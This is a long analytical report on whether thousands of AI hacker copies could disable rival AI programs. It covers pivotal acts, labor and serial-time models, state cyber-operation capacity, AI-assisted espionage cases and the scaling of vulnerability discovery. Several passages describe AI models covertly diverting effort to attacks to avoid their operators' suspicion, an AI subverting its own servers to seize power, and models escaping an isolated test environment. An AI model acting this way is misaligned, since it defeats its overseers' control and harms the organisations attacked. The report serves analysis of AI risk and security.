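# Could many AI hackers disable rival AI programs, or would it take superhuman insight?

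## The question and where it comes from

Some strategies for advanced AI assume that whoever leads in the technology could stop everyone else by attacking their computers. In writing on AI safety, such an attack is meant to keep a careless developer from building something catastrophic. In writing on national security, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, which also depends on such attacks working.

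Suppose the leading AI developer has an AI that hacks about as well as a skilled human professional. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, day and night, and wants to stop every rival AI program in the world within a few months. A very large supply of ordinary skilled labor might be enough, or the developer may have to wait for an AI that finds methods no human would find. Even that might not overcome some obstacles, such as a machine with no connection to the outside world.

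### What an attacker would have to stop

A rival AI program is a competing company's or state's effort to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It includes specialized chips, the data centers that house, power and cool them, and the software that makes many thousands of chips work together. It also includes training data, the models themselves (stored as weights, the numbers that training produces) and staff who know how to combine these parts. An attack can damage one part without affecting the others.

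How many such programs exist depends on what counts as one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls computing capacity a critical ingredient of AI development and estimates how much of it five of the top frontier developers use. If only those developers count, an attacker has few targets. But most of the world's AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, although the top labs may capture a much larger share within a few years. An attack that halted the leading labs could therefore leave most AI chips running, and their owners might start their own programs or rent capacity to the labs that were attacked.

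A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to take control or do damage. If every door in an apartment block has the same brand of lock, with a latch that doesn't quite catch, the loose latch is the vulnerability, and a way to slip it open with a plastic card is an exploit. While the manufacturer doesn't know about the latch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. The card trick is also called a zero-day. If the tenant's valuables are in a locked cabinet, the burglar needs a second exploit, and the two together make an exploit chain. Once the manufacturer learns of the problem and sends out a new latch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the card trick still works on every door whose owner hasn't fitted the new latch.

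### Whether the premise is realistic

At least part of the skill that the scenario assumes already exists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach that level. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human guidance. Or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI adds the condition that the model has "the right tools and access", but an outside attacker starts without access to a rival's systems.

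The supply of copies looks even less like an obstacle. An AI copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run at once on the same weights, with the same skills and blind spots. Inference compute, the computation spent running a model on tasks, limits their number. People often count it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 19 trillion tokens a day and divided that by the number of tokens in a human working day. Based on human thinking speed, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, which implies some 80 million workers. Based on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length, the result is between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers,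 with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

That estimate, offered as speculative, covers only tasks that AI could already do. Hacking may also use more tokens per hour of human work than the tasks the estimate is based on. Still, 10,000 hackers would take only about 0.14 percent of the central figure and 2.5 percent of the lowest. If an operation's workload, the hours of skilled human work it would take, were the only obstacle, a leading developer could probably supply the labor.

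### Pivotal acts

In AI safety, stopping every rival is the standard example of a pivotal act, an action that changes the world enough to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Arbital is a website about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the entry, researchers were using the term by late 2021 for good events that "upset the current gameboard".

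Arbital defines "pivotal act" narrowly so that people can't stretch the term to cover work that is merely useful. It compares the future to a deck of cards with a few aces in it, each standing for a superintelligence. Red aces are good outcomes, black aces are ruinous ones, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that shifts the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by one percent is not. One of the entry's candidates for a pivotal act is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, possibly only for a time. A cyberattack that delayed every rival by two weeks would fall well short of that.

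Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such an act is needed. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. On this view, a leader who builds a safe system and then does nothing only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs" (the graphics processing units that train and run most AI models). Yudkowsky does not propose doing this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. In a comment on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky said the blunt wording was a way to be frank that such acts are frightening.

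Even an act on that scale might not qualify, because how long the damage lasts matters as much as how far it reaches. In *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a forum thread about destroying chip factories, one participant doubted that the world would be in an obviously better position ten years later. Someone replied that a person who expects catastrophe within six months to two years would be gaining five to twenty times as long to solve the alignment problem.

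*AGI Ruin* also claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to be within reach of an AI weak enough to be safe without any special design, yet strong enough to keep every other developer from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without AI. Yudkowsky holds that nothing meets all three conditions, because the people in the way are about as capable as those who want to stop them. He argues that getting past such opponents means relying on a system "that can do things you could not figure out how to do yourself". That system could not learn by trial and error either, since other people would notice before it had failed a thousand times at burning all GPUs. Critch opposes pivotal acts by a single developer, but he quotes the passage on weak acts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and calls the realization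 important.

The argument's assumption that disabling rival AI programs takes superhuman insight is open to question. People can be unable to do something because they cannot work out how, or because there are too few of them. Many copies of an AI, each as good as a human hacker, would remove only the second limit. If numbers alone were enough to disable every rival, a developer would not need a system with ideas beyond its makers' own, and part of the case against weak acts would fail. The rest would stand, because ten thousand capable hackers would not be weak enough to be safe, and they would have to stay under control while attacking other people's computers.

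### Why cyberattack comes first

Critch's earlier essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) lists ways a developer might forcibly shut down other projects. The first is cyber sabotage (hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data), followed by physical sabotage with tiny robots, media campaigns, and threats.

*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a reason to look at cyberattacks early. Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, was describing how AI systems might seize power from people, not how a developer might stop its competitors, but the same economics apply. An AI at this stage can do an enormous amount of thinking but has very little physical property, which favors actions that don't depend on a large existing stock of things. Shulman compares this to improvements in computing, where better software speeds up every chip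 already in use, while a better chip design helps only with chips that factories have yet to make. Shulman names cyberattacks and pathogen design as two fields that require a lot of knowledge and little equipment. North Korea, for example, steals money around the world with cyber capabilities that Shulman calls puny next to those of the United States or China.

The argument ranks the options but doesn't show that the best one is good enough. As Shulman told Patel, nobody builds a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. The AI in Shulman's takeover scenario also has an advantage over a developer attacking its rivals, which would have to start from outside their systems. The AI begins by subverting the servers it already runs on, and may have helped write the software that guards them.

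### An exchange in 2022

In the discussion that followed *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one commenter suggested that an AI able to destroy all competing projects would be a sign of very fast progress. Another disagreed, saying the AI might merely have taken a month to find a few bugs in Linux and TensorFlow, two widely used pieces of software, and make a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. On this view, the work is skilled but ordinary, and the AI simply does it sooner.

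A third reader answered that resources and time constrain pivotal acts, and that intelligence does little to help carry out an idea faster. The reader also raised practical objections to the cyber version. The attack has to reach its targets, and some networks aren't connected to the public internet. It has to succeed nearly everywhere before anyone raises the alarm. Rivals use different operating systems, different versions and private code, so "a few bugs" could become hundreds of separate exploits. Centrifuges spin fast enough to tear themselves apart, but software that stops a graphics chip usually leaves it intact. Companies also keep spare machines in storage and backups off the network.

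Neither side offered measurements, and the third reader set a severe standard, requiring the attack to hit every adversary and physically destroy the hardware. A leader who needed only a year's delay could settle for less. Adding hackers would answer some of the objections but not all. Finding hundreds of exploits instead of a few is more of the same work, which thousands of AI copies could divide among themselves. But hackers working only through the network could not reach an offline backup, no matter how many or how brilliant they were.

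### Labor-scalable and insight-limited tasks

To make the disagreement easier to handle, let P(n, s, T) be the probability that n workers, each of skill s, complete a task by deadline T. Fix s at the level of a good human professional, fix T, and let n grow.

A task is labor-scalable if increasing n can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. The simplest case is a search in which each worker has the same small, independent chance p of success before the deadline, so that P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a single worker will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 workers will succeed 63 percent of the time and 5,000 more than 99 percent of the time.

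A task is insight-limited if P stays at or near zero however large n becomes, because some step needs an idea beyond workers of that skill. In the formula, p is zero, so increasing n leaves P at zero. A higher s, meaning a more capable mind, would help.

In the third possibility, neither more workers nor better ones raise P very far, because the attacker lacks something other than skill. This may be access to an isolated machine, secrecy that lasts until the attack is complete, or serial time, which must pass in sequence and which extra workers cannot shorten. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that even these instances may have to wait for the physical world, or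 the software they interact with, to respond. If a necessary wait is longer than T, then P is zero for every n and every s.

Real tasks can fall between these cases. AI copies share their blind spots, so their chances of success are not independent, and P may climb, then level off well below 1. The deadline matters too, because a task that is hopeless in a month may be labor-scalable over three years.

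If an operation requires several steps to succeed, its chance of success can't exceed that of its least likely step. Suppose there are ten independent steps, and labor has raised the chance of success to 99 percent on nine of them, but the tenth is stuck at 30 percent. The whole operation then succeeds about 27 percent of the time, and perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 30 percent. Having to stop more targets also lowers the chance of success. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance against each of five rivals stops all five only 59 percent of the time.

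## How much labor a major cyber operation takes

Whether thousands of AI copies could carry out a major cyberattack depends first on how much labor it takes. Attackers don't report their hours, so investigators estimate the labor from the evidence they find, and their estimates for the same attack differ by a factor of ten or more. How many days the attack would take is a separate question, because extra copies can't shorten the time taken by steps that must happen one after another.

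### The stages of an operation

Large operations by state-backed hackers tend to go through similar stages, although attackers often return to an earlier one. The first is reconnaissance, which means finding out what software the target runs, who works there and which suppliers it trusts. Most of this is reading and cataloging, which many workers can share. In the largest operations, it may take hundreds of analysts months, or a smaller group years.

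Attackers also need infrastructure, mainly computers around the world that relay their traffic and hide where it comes from. A large group may use a thousand or more. Setting them up is repetitive and also easy to divide among workers. Making tools, the software that will run inside the target, is closer to ordinary engineering. By one estimate, Stuxnet took ten skilled engineers two to three years, or 40,000 to 60,000 hours if each worked 2,000 hours a year. A team can split up a program, but the parts have to fit together, and each round of testing has to finish before work on the next version can begin.

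The effort needed for entry, the first foothold inside a target, varies widely. In the SolarWinds attack of 2019 and 2020, which the US government attributes to Russia, hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. The update went to 18,000 organizations, and the hackers chose their victims from among them. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Kevin Mandia, the head of the security company FireEye, guessed that the attackers had started with a list of five to ten suppliers and worked out which ones they could get into. But the same group entered other organizations by trying passwords, some of which had probably leaked in earlier breaches.

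Once inside, attackers move through the network toward the systems they want. Every network is different, and what they find on one machine determines where they go next, so a hundred workers can't easily divide the search of one network, though they can each search a different one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives this movement through a network as an example of a stage that needed human judgment before advanced AI.

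In the last stage, spies copy and read data, which can absorb almost any amount of labor, while saboteurs do damage. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the SolarWinds attackers could have used their access for destruction, but that interfering with systems is a good way to get caught. Most public estimates of labor come from spying. An attacker who wanted to stop rival AI programs would have less to read, but would need to prepare the damage at every target before causing any of it.

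### From headcount to hours

The best-known estimate for SolarWinds comes from Microsoft, which estimated how many people the engineering steps it had seen in the attack would have required. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the answer was "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers", according to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021).

The security researcher Robert Graham disagreed on his blog, Errata Security (2021). He accepted that Microsoft might need 1,000 engineers to reproduce the attack, but concluded that fewer than 100 had carried it out. He argued that reproducing software takes about ten times the effort of creating it, because the team copying it must match a specification, while the original team could build whatever suited it. He compared this to a painting made of random strokes, easy to make but very hard to copy. Graham also pointed out that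 big companies often pay ten times the original investment to buy a startup whose product they could try to build themselves.

The factor of ten is a rule of thumb from someone with long experience, not a measurement. But Graham's objection to Microsoft's method is good, because an attacker can take any path that opens up, while an engineer estimating the labor afterward has to estimate it for that exact path. Microsoft was also among the victims, which gave Smith a reason to describe the attackers as formidable.

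Neither man said how long these people worked, so the headcount alone doesn't give the total labor. A simple model in a 2023 fellowship project on catastrophic risks from AI estimates it. The model lowers Smith's figure to 200 people to allow for exaggeration and assumes each worked the equivalent of eight full-time weeks. At 40 hours a week, that comes to 64,000 hours. The model uses 10,000 hours as a lower bound for an attack on a high-value target, such as a government department or critical infrastructure. That figure is based partly on a guess about how long it takes to set up a thousand relay computers.

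The eight-week figure is the weakest part of the calculation. The attackers were testing their access to SolarWinds by October 2019, and investigators detected the campaign about 14 months later, in December 2020. If 1,000 people had worked full-time throughout, they would have put in about 2.4 million hours, roughly 75 times the 32,000 hours that 100 people would work in eight weeks. The public evidence can't rule out either total.

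The difference may not matter much to a leading AI developer. The 10,000 AI hackers considered earlier, working day and night at human speed, would complete 2.4 million hours of work in about ten days if they could divide it perfectly.

Labor has been a constraint for human attackers. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of attacks down. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect cheap AI labor to remove the constraint on attackers. An attacker who can try thousands of organizations at almost no extra cost will profit even if nearly all the attempts fail.

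That argument applies to criminals, who don't care which victims they get, but a developer trying to stop its rivals needs to hit specific targets. Graham himself says he could break into some Facebook account within seconds by trying one common password on a long list of addresses, but would probably never get into a particular person's account. Cheap labor therefore helps an attacker who needs any thirty victims much more than one who needs five specific ones.

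### What separates a syndicate from a state

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, defines five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) based on the people, time and money behind an attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories to assess threats to AI companies' research secrets.

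| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Rough workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 25–50 hours |
| OC2: individual professionals | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 120–240 hours |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 5,000–10,000 hours |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 | One year | $10 million | 200,000 hours |
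| OC5: top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 4 million hours or more |

The workloads in the last column are this report's estimates, not RAND's, calculated by taking "several" as three to six, a working year as 2,000 hours and "years" as at least two. The OC3 figures cover only outside groups because an insider needs far fewer hours.

On this scale, the fellowship model's lower bound of 10,000 hours is about what a crime syndicate could manage. The model's estimate for SolarWinds, 64,000 hours, is less than a third of the labor in a standard state operation, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of those a year. The estimate looks low for an attack that Smith called unprecedented in sophistication and scale, so the true workload may well have been higher.

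An operation with 10,000 AI copies would have ten times the headcount of even an OC5 operation, which has 1,000 people, but headcount is only part of what defines the category. Those people also have expertise years ahead of anything public, infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, and the ability to use a state's legal powers and intercept communications.

These advantages make a state's operations look cheaper than they are. RAND notes that states keep and reuse their capabilities, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. An AI developer without a government behind it would have to bear the full cost of developing these capabilities, and labor alone could not provide all of them. RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model, including bribery and armed break-ins as well as hacking. Eight of them are probably infeasible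 for the three lower categories of attacker but feasible for states.

RAND designed the categories for theft, not sabotage. The experts it consulted disagreed more about strong attackers than weak ones, so the top two capability rows, OC4 and OC5, are the least certain.

### From hours to days

The fellowship model turns a workload into calendar time with one formula:

T = W / (N · V · F)

T is the time the attack takes and W is the workload, both in hours. N is the number of AI copies, and V is how many times faster than a human each one works. F is the fraction of their effort that goes into the attack. The model includes F because it describes an AI that attacks against its operators' wishes and has to do mostly legitimate work to avoid suspicion. If the developer has authorized the operation, F is 1.

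Suppose 100 copies work at five times human speed and secretly devote 1 percent of their effort to a 10,000-hour attack. The formula gives 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. If their developer had ordered the attack, the same copies could devote all their effort to it and finish in 20 hours. If 1,000 copies worked 1,000 times faster than people and spent a tenth of their effort on the attack, the formula would give six minutes. That is unrealistic, because taking over a network requires a series of dependent steps, and few organizations can install even a software update in six minutes.

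The formula gives an absurd result because it treats all the work as divisible. If W is 10,000 hours, it implies that 10,000 workers could finish in an hour, even though most would have nothing to do until others reported back. The fellowship model also assumes that hacking is labor-scalable, so that enough people of ordinary hacking ability can replace a skilled hacker. That is the point in dispute, and measurements of AI skill are a better test of it.

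The first problem is easier to fix. For an authorized operation, where F is 1, the time can be split into three parts:

T = L + Ws/V + Wp/(N · V)

L is time spent waiting, for example for a target to install an update, and neither faster copies nor extra copies shorten it. Ws is serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before, so faster copies shorten it but extra copies don't. Wp is work that can be divided among copies, so both faster copies and extra copies shorten it. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run on more processors.

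The SolarWinds operation involved both work and waiting. The attackers showed in October 2019 that they could insert code, then took four or five months to produce the real implant, Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee. They designed it to look like the software's normal traffic. Once installed, it did nothing for 11 days, so that anyone who noticed it would be less likely to connect it with the update. The months of design must have included both work that had to be done in sequence and work that could be divided among people, but nobody outside the operation knows how much of each. Graham's description on Errata Security suggests that the sequential part was large, since he saw a steady effort over several years in which each lucky result made the next step possible.

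An example with invented but plausible inputs shows roughly how much each part matters. W is 64,000 hours, 5 percent of which is serial. There are 1,000 copies working at five times human speed, and L is 60 days.

- Waiting takes 60 days.
- The serial work is 3,200 hours, which takes 640 hours at five times human speed, or 26.7 days.
- The divisible work is 60,800 hours. Shared among 1,000 copies at that speed, it takes about 12 hours, or half a day.

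The total is about 87 days. The simple formula would have given 13 hours. Changing only the number of copies gives these results:

| AI copies | Days to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 593 |
| 10 | 137 |
| 100 | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 87.2 |
| 10,000 | 86.7 |

The first hundred copies cut the time by more than 500 days. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 saves about 11 hours. Doubling the speed of 1,000 copies would save two weeks, and halving the waiting time would save a month.

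The result depends heavily on the serial share. The operation takes 66 days if that share is 1 percent and 167 days if it is 20 percent. With the same 1,000 copies and total workload, a developer would meet a three-month deadline in the first case but miss it in the second.

Extra copies are more useful against several targets. If the same 1,000 copies attacked five rivals at once, with 200 copies and a full 64,000-hour workload for each, the campaign would take about 89 days. That is only two days longer than attacking one rival, provided the attacks didn't interfere with each other. The formula estimates only how long the work takes, not whether it succeeds. It also leaves out coordination, which would make very large numbers of copies look somewhat worse.

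### How much of the work AI has done

Hackers have already handed much of this labor to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

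Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords on further systems, and what data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

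These figures come from the group's use of Claude, which was all that Anthropic could see. They may leave out other human work, such as building the software that directed the copies. Even if the figures are complete, supplying 10 percent of a 64,000-hour operation would take human operators 6,400 hours, the equivalent of 40 people working full-time for four weeks, and adding copies would not reduce that.

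People spent some of their effort checking Claude's work, because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. False reports mainly waste a spy's time, but they would be more serious for an attacker preparing to hit every rival at once, who needs to know in advance which intrusions worked.

The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts saw the coordination and the volume of work as the new elements. That assessment and the low success rate both fit the idea of AI as additional labor. If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking into all five rivals in a given set, though a determined attacker would put more work into each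 and try again after failing.

AI took on more of the work over the following year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. This attribution fits reports that the group is Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote and tested it until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

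A Chinese-speaking group whose operators included at least two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations. Its AI agents divided up reconnaissance, saved their progress between sessions and kept looking for vulnerabilities while the operators were away. The group stole student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In a criminal case, an attacker broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also obtained login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

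Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often such operations succeed. They may also understate what AI could do, because none of the attackers used Anthropic's most capable models. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stand out more for their skill at orchestrating AI than for their technical skill.

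These operations do not always technically require human approval. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards and no reliably enforced limits on where they could go. An attacker could drop the approvals to save human time, but would then have to rely on the AI's judgment about what had worked and which systems to touch.

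Another case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved attacks on AI companies. A Russian-speaking criminal got into one AI vendor's test environment and stole the keys the vendor used to access several companies' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, using AI agents to do reconnaissance and test for weaknesses in parallel. The attacker wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and tried more than a dozen approaches, but none worked.

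## Whether more searching keeps finding new vulnerabilities

An attacker who has tried all the known ways into a system can look for a vulnerability that nobody else has found. Thousands of AI copies could join the search, but most of them would add little if the flaws run out or if each one takes far more work to find than the last.

### Discovery as repeated chances

One way to model a search is as a series of tries, each with some chance of finding each flaw. A try might be one run of a testing tool, or one AI copy reading through a program. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single try finds flaw i. If the tries are independent, all n of them miss that flaw with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of different flaws found is therefore

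E(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over every flaw in the software. Each term is the earlier formula for a labor-scalable search, applied to one flaw.

Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 1 percent chance of turning up on any try, and 100 hard ones, each with a 0.001 percent chance.

| Tries | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.1 |
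| 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

The first 1,000 tries find about 101 flaws, or one for every ten tries. The next 9,000 find eight or nine, which is more than 1,000 tries per flaw. Someone who stopped after 1,000 tries might think the program was almost clean, although 99 of the hard flaws would remain.

Suppose the defender has fixed every easy flaw, and the attacker needs to find just one of the 100 hard ones. Each try then has about a 0.1 percent chance of success, the same as each worker had in the earlier example, so 5,000 tries would almost certainly find one. If only one particular flaw would work, perhaps because the target doesn't use the parts of the program that contain the others, the attacker would need about 500,000 tries to be equally sure. If no searcher of that skill would ever recognize the flaw, the search is insight-limited.

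### The cost of random testing

Real programs have many grades of difficulty, not two. Researchers have measured how this affects fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested 294 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time.

They found that known flaws are easy to rediscover, and that doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes. One machine took an average of five hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of known vulnerabilities, and they calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute.

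Each doubling of the number of machines searching for flaws added roughly the same number of discoveries, so finding flaws at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines. If each doubling yielded one new flaw, going from 1,000 machines to 10,000 would add only three or four. Böhme and Falk give the example of Google fuzzing its software on 25,000 machines until a month's work finds nothing new. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many again, or 250 million machines, would expect to find five bugs or fewer in the same time.

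The cause is that a few flaws are very easy to hit and a great many are extremely rare. In a simulation that Böhme and Falk used to explain their results, each flaw was about half as likely to turn up as the next easier one, so doubling the number of machines uncovered roughly one more. The rule fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find, or if only one is left.

Their evidence on vulnerabilities is narrower than the totals suggest, because only 25 of the programs came with known vulnerabilities to count, one in each. For the rest, the researchers measured crashes or how much of the program's code the fuzzer reached. They also estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the times recorded on single machines. This assumes that every machine immediately shares its discoveries with all the others, so real fleets would do worse. In a preliminary test, 32 fuzzers that didn't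 share their discoveries scaled little better than fuzzers that learn nothing from earlier inputs.

### Reading code instead of guessing

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if it tries an input that triggers it. If only one input in a trillion does, a purely random fuzzer has a one-in-a-trillion chance on each try, however obvious the mistake looks in the code. A reader who understands the code can notice the mistake and work out which input would trigger it.

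Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected partners, found it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run, in which the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check.

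In the formula, understanding raises p. If a better searcher had a 0.1 percent chance of spotting each of the hard flaws in the example, instead of 0.001 percent, 1,000 tries would find 63 of them rather than one. The weaker searcher would need 100,000 tries to find as many. Security practitioners who discussed the fuzzing results with Böhme and Falk made a similar point, that better search methods can reduce the amount of searching needed by orders of magnitude. But any searcher still finds some flaws harder than others, so returns diminish again once it has found the easy ones.

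Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated searching adds in *HoF-Bench*, using 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system made by their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small, inexpensive models each made four passes through the original code, looking for the same flaws. On average, a single pass found 68 percent of what the same model found in four. The best model found 65 flaws in its four passes. All ten models together found 84 in 40 passes, only 19 more.

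One pass by each of four leading models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the 65 found by four passes of the best model. An attacker running thousands of copies of a single model would not get this benefit of using different models.

All 40 passes missed eleven flaws, nine of them in programs written in C, a language common in basic infrastructure. More passes might have found them, because a flaw with a 1 percent chance of being found per pass would be missed by all 40 about two times in three. The test was easier than a real search, because the researchers told each model which files to examine and an AI had already found every flaw on the list.

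*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on a harder set of six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. Even when given the right file, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found only two. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, found none. Results like these can't show whether a model needs more tries or would never succeed. Finding out would take many more attempts at the flaws the models missed.

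### Searching many programs instead of one

If each new flaw in a program is harder to find than the last, a searcher can move to another program, where the easy flaws may not have been found yet. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) tested this strategy with people. Twelve staff from the US military's Cyber Command formed two teams of six with similar experience. After a day of training, one team spent four working days searching two programs in depth, while the other could choose from about 1,000 programs. The teams then swapped strategies for another four days.

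All the programs came from an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. In the breadth-first strategy, beginners did only enough work on each program to let a fuzzer test it. If that was difficult, they wrote down what they had learned, left the program for a more experienced colleague and went on to the next. The researchers later ran each of the teams' fuzzing setups three times, for 24 hours each time.

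| Team and strategy | Fuzzing setups built | Bugs found in each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The breadth-first bugs were also more varied and more relevant to security. For both teams combined, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002, against a threshold of 0.020), but neither team's results met the threshold on their own. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and the two were harder than average to analyze. Nosco and colleagues agree, but reply that this is the reason to search broadly, because real systems offer many targets and committing to one is not the easiest way to find bugs.

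The strategy suits AI copies because it splits a search into many small, separate jobs that don't all need an expert. Carlini and colleagues organize their AI searches similarly. Claude first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Each copy then gets a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, so hundreds of copies are less likely to report the same flaw.

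An attacker who wants to stop particular AI companies has fewer programs to choose from, but each company runs many, and a large program has many parts. A web browser, for example, contains separate code for video, networking and displaying pages. If only one part was useful to attack and it was already well tested, the attacker would have to search it in depth. Nosco and colleagues cite Google researchers who took that approach to Apple's Safari browser and found 26 bugs in a year with tools they had built for the job.

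### Whether the flaws run out

Security experts disagree about how many flaws are left to find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) describes the main positions. Dan Geer believes vulnerabilities are scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones still makes software much safer. If flaws are sparse, defenders could eventually find and fix nearly all of them, leaving little for an attacker who started late, but if they are dense, more searching will keep finding new ones.

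Spring concludes that there is always another vulnerability, basing the argument on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Spring imagines a method that labels every state a program can reach as secure or vulnerable. To cover every state, the method would have to determine whether the states ever end, which is the same as determining whether the program stops. No general method can do that, so none can list every vulnerability.

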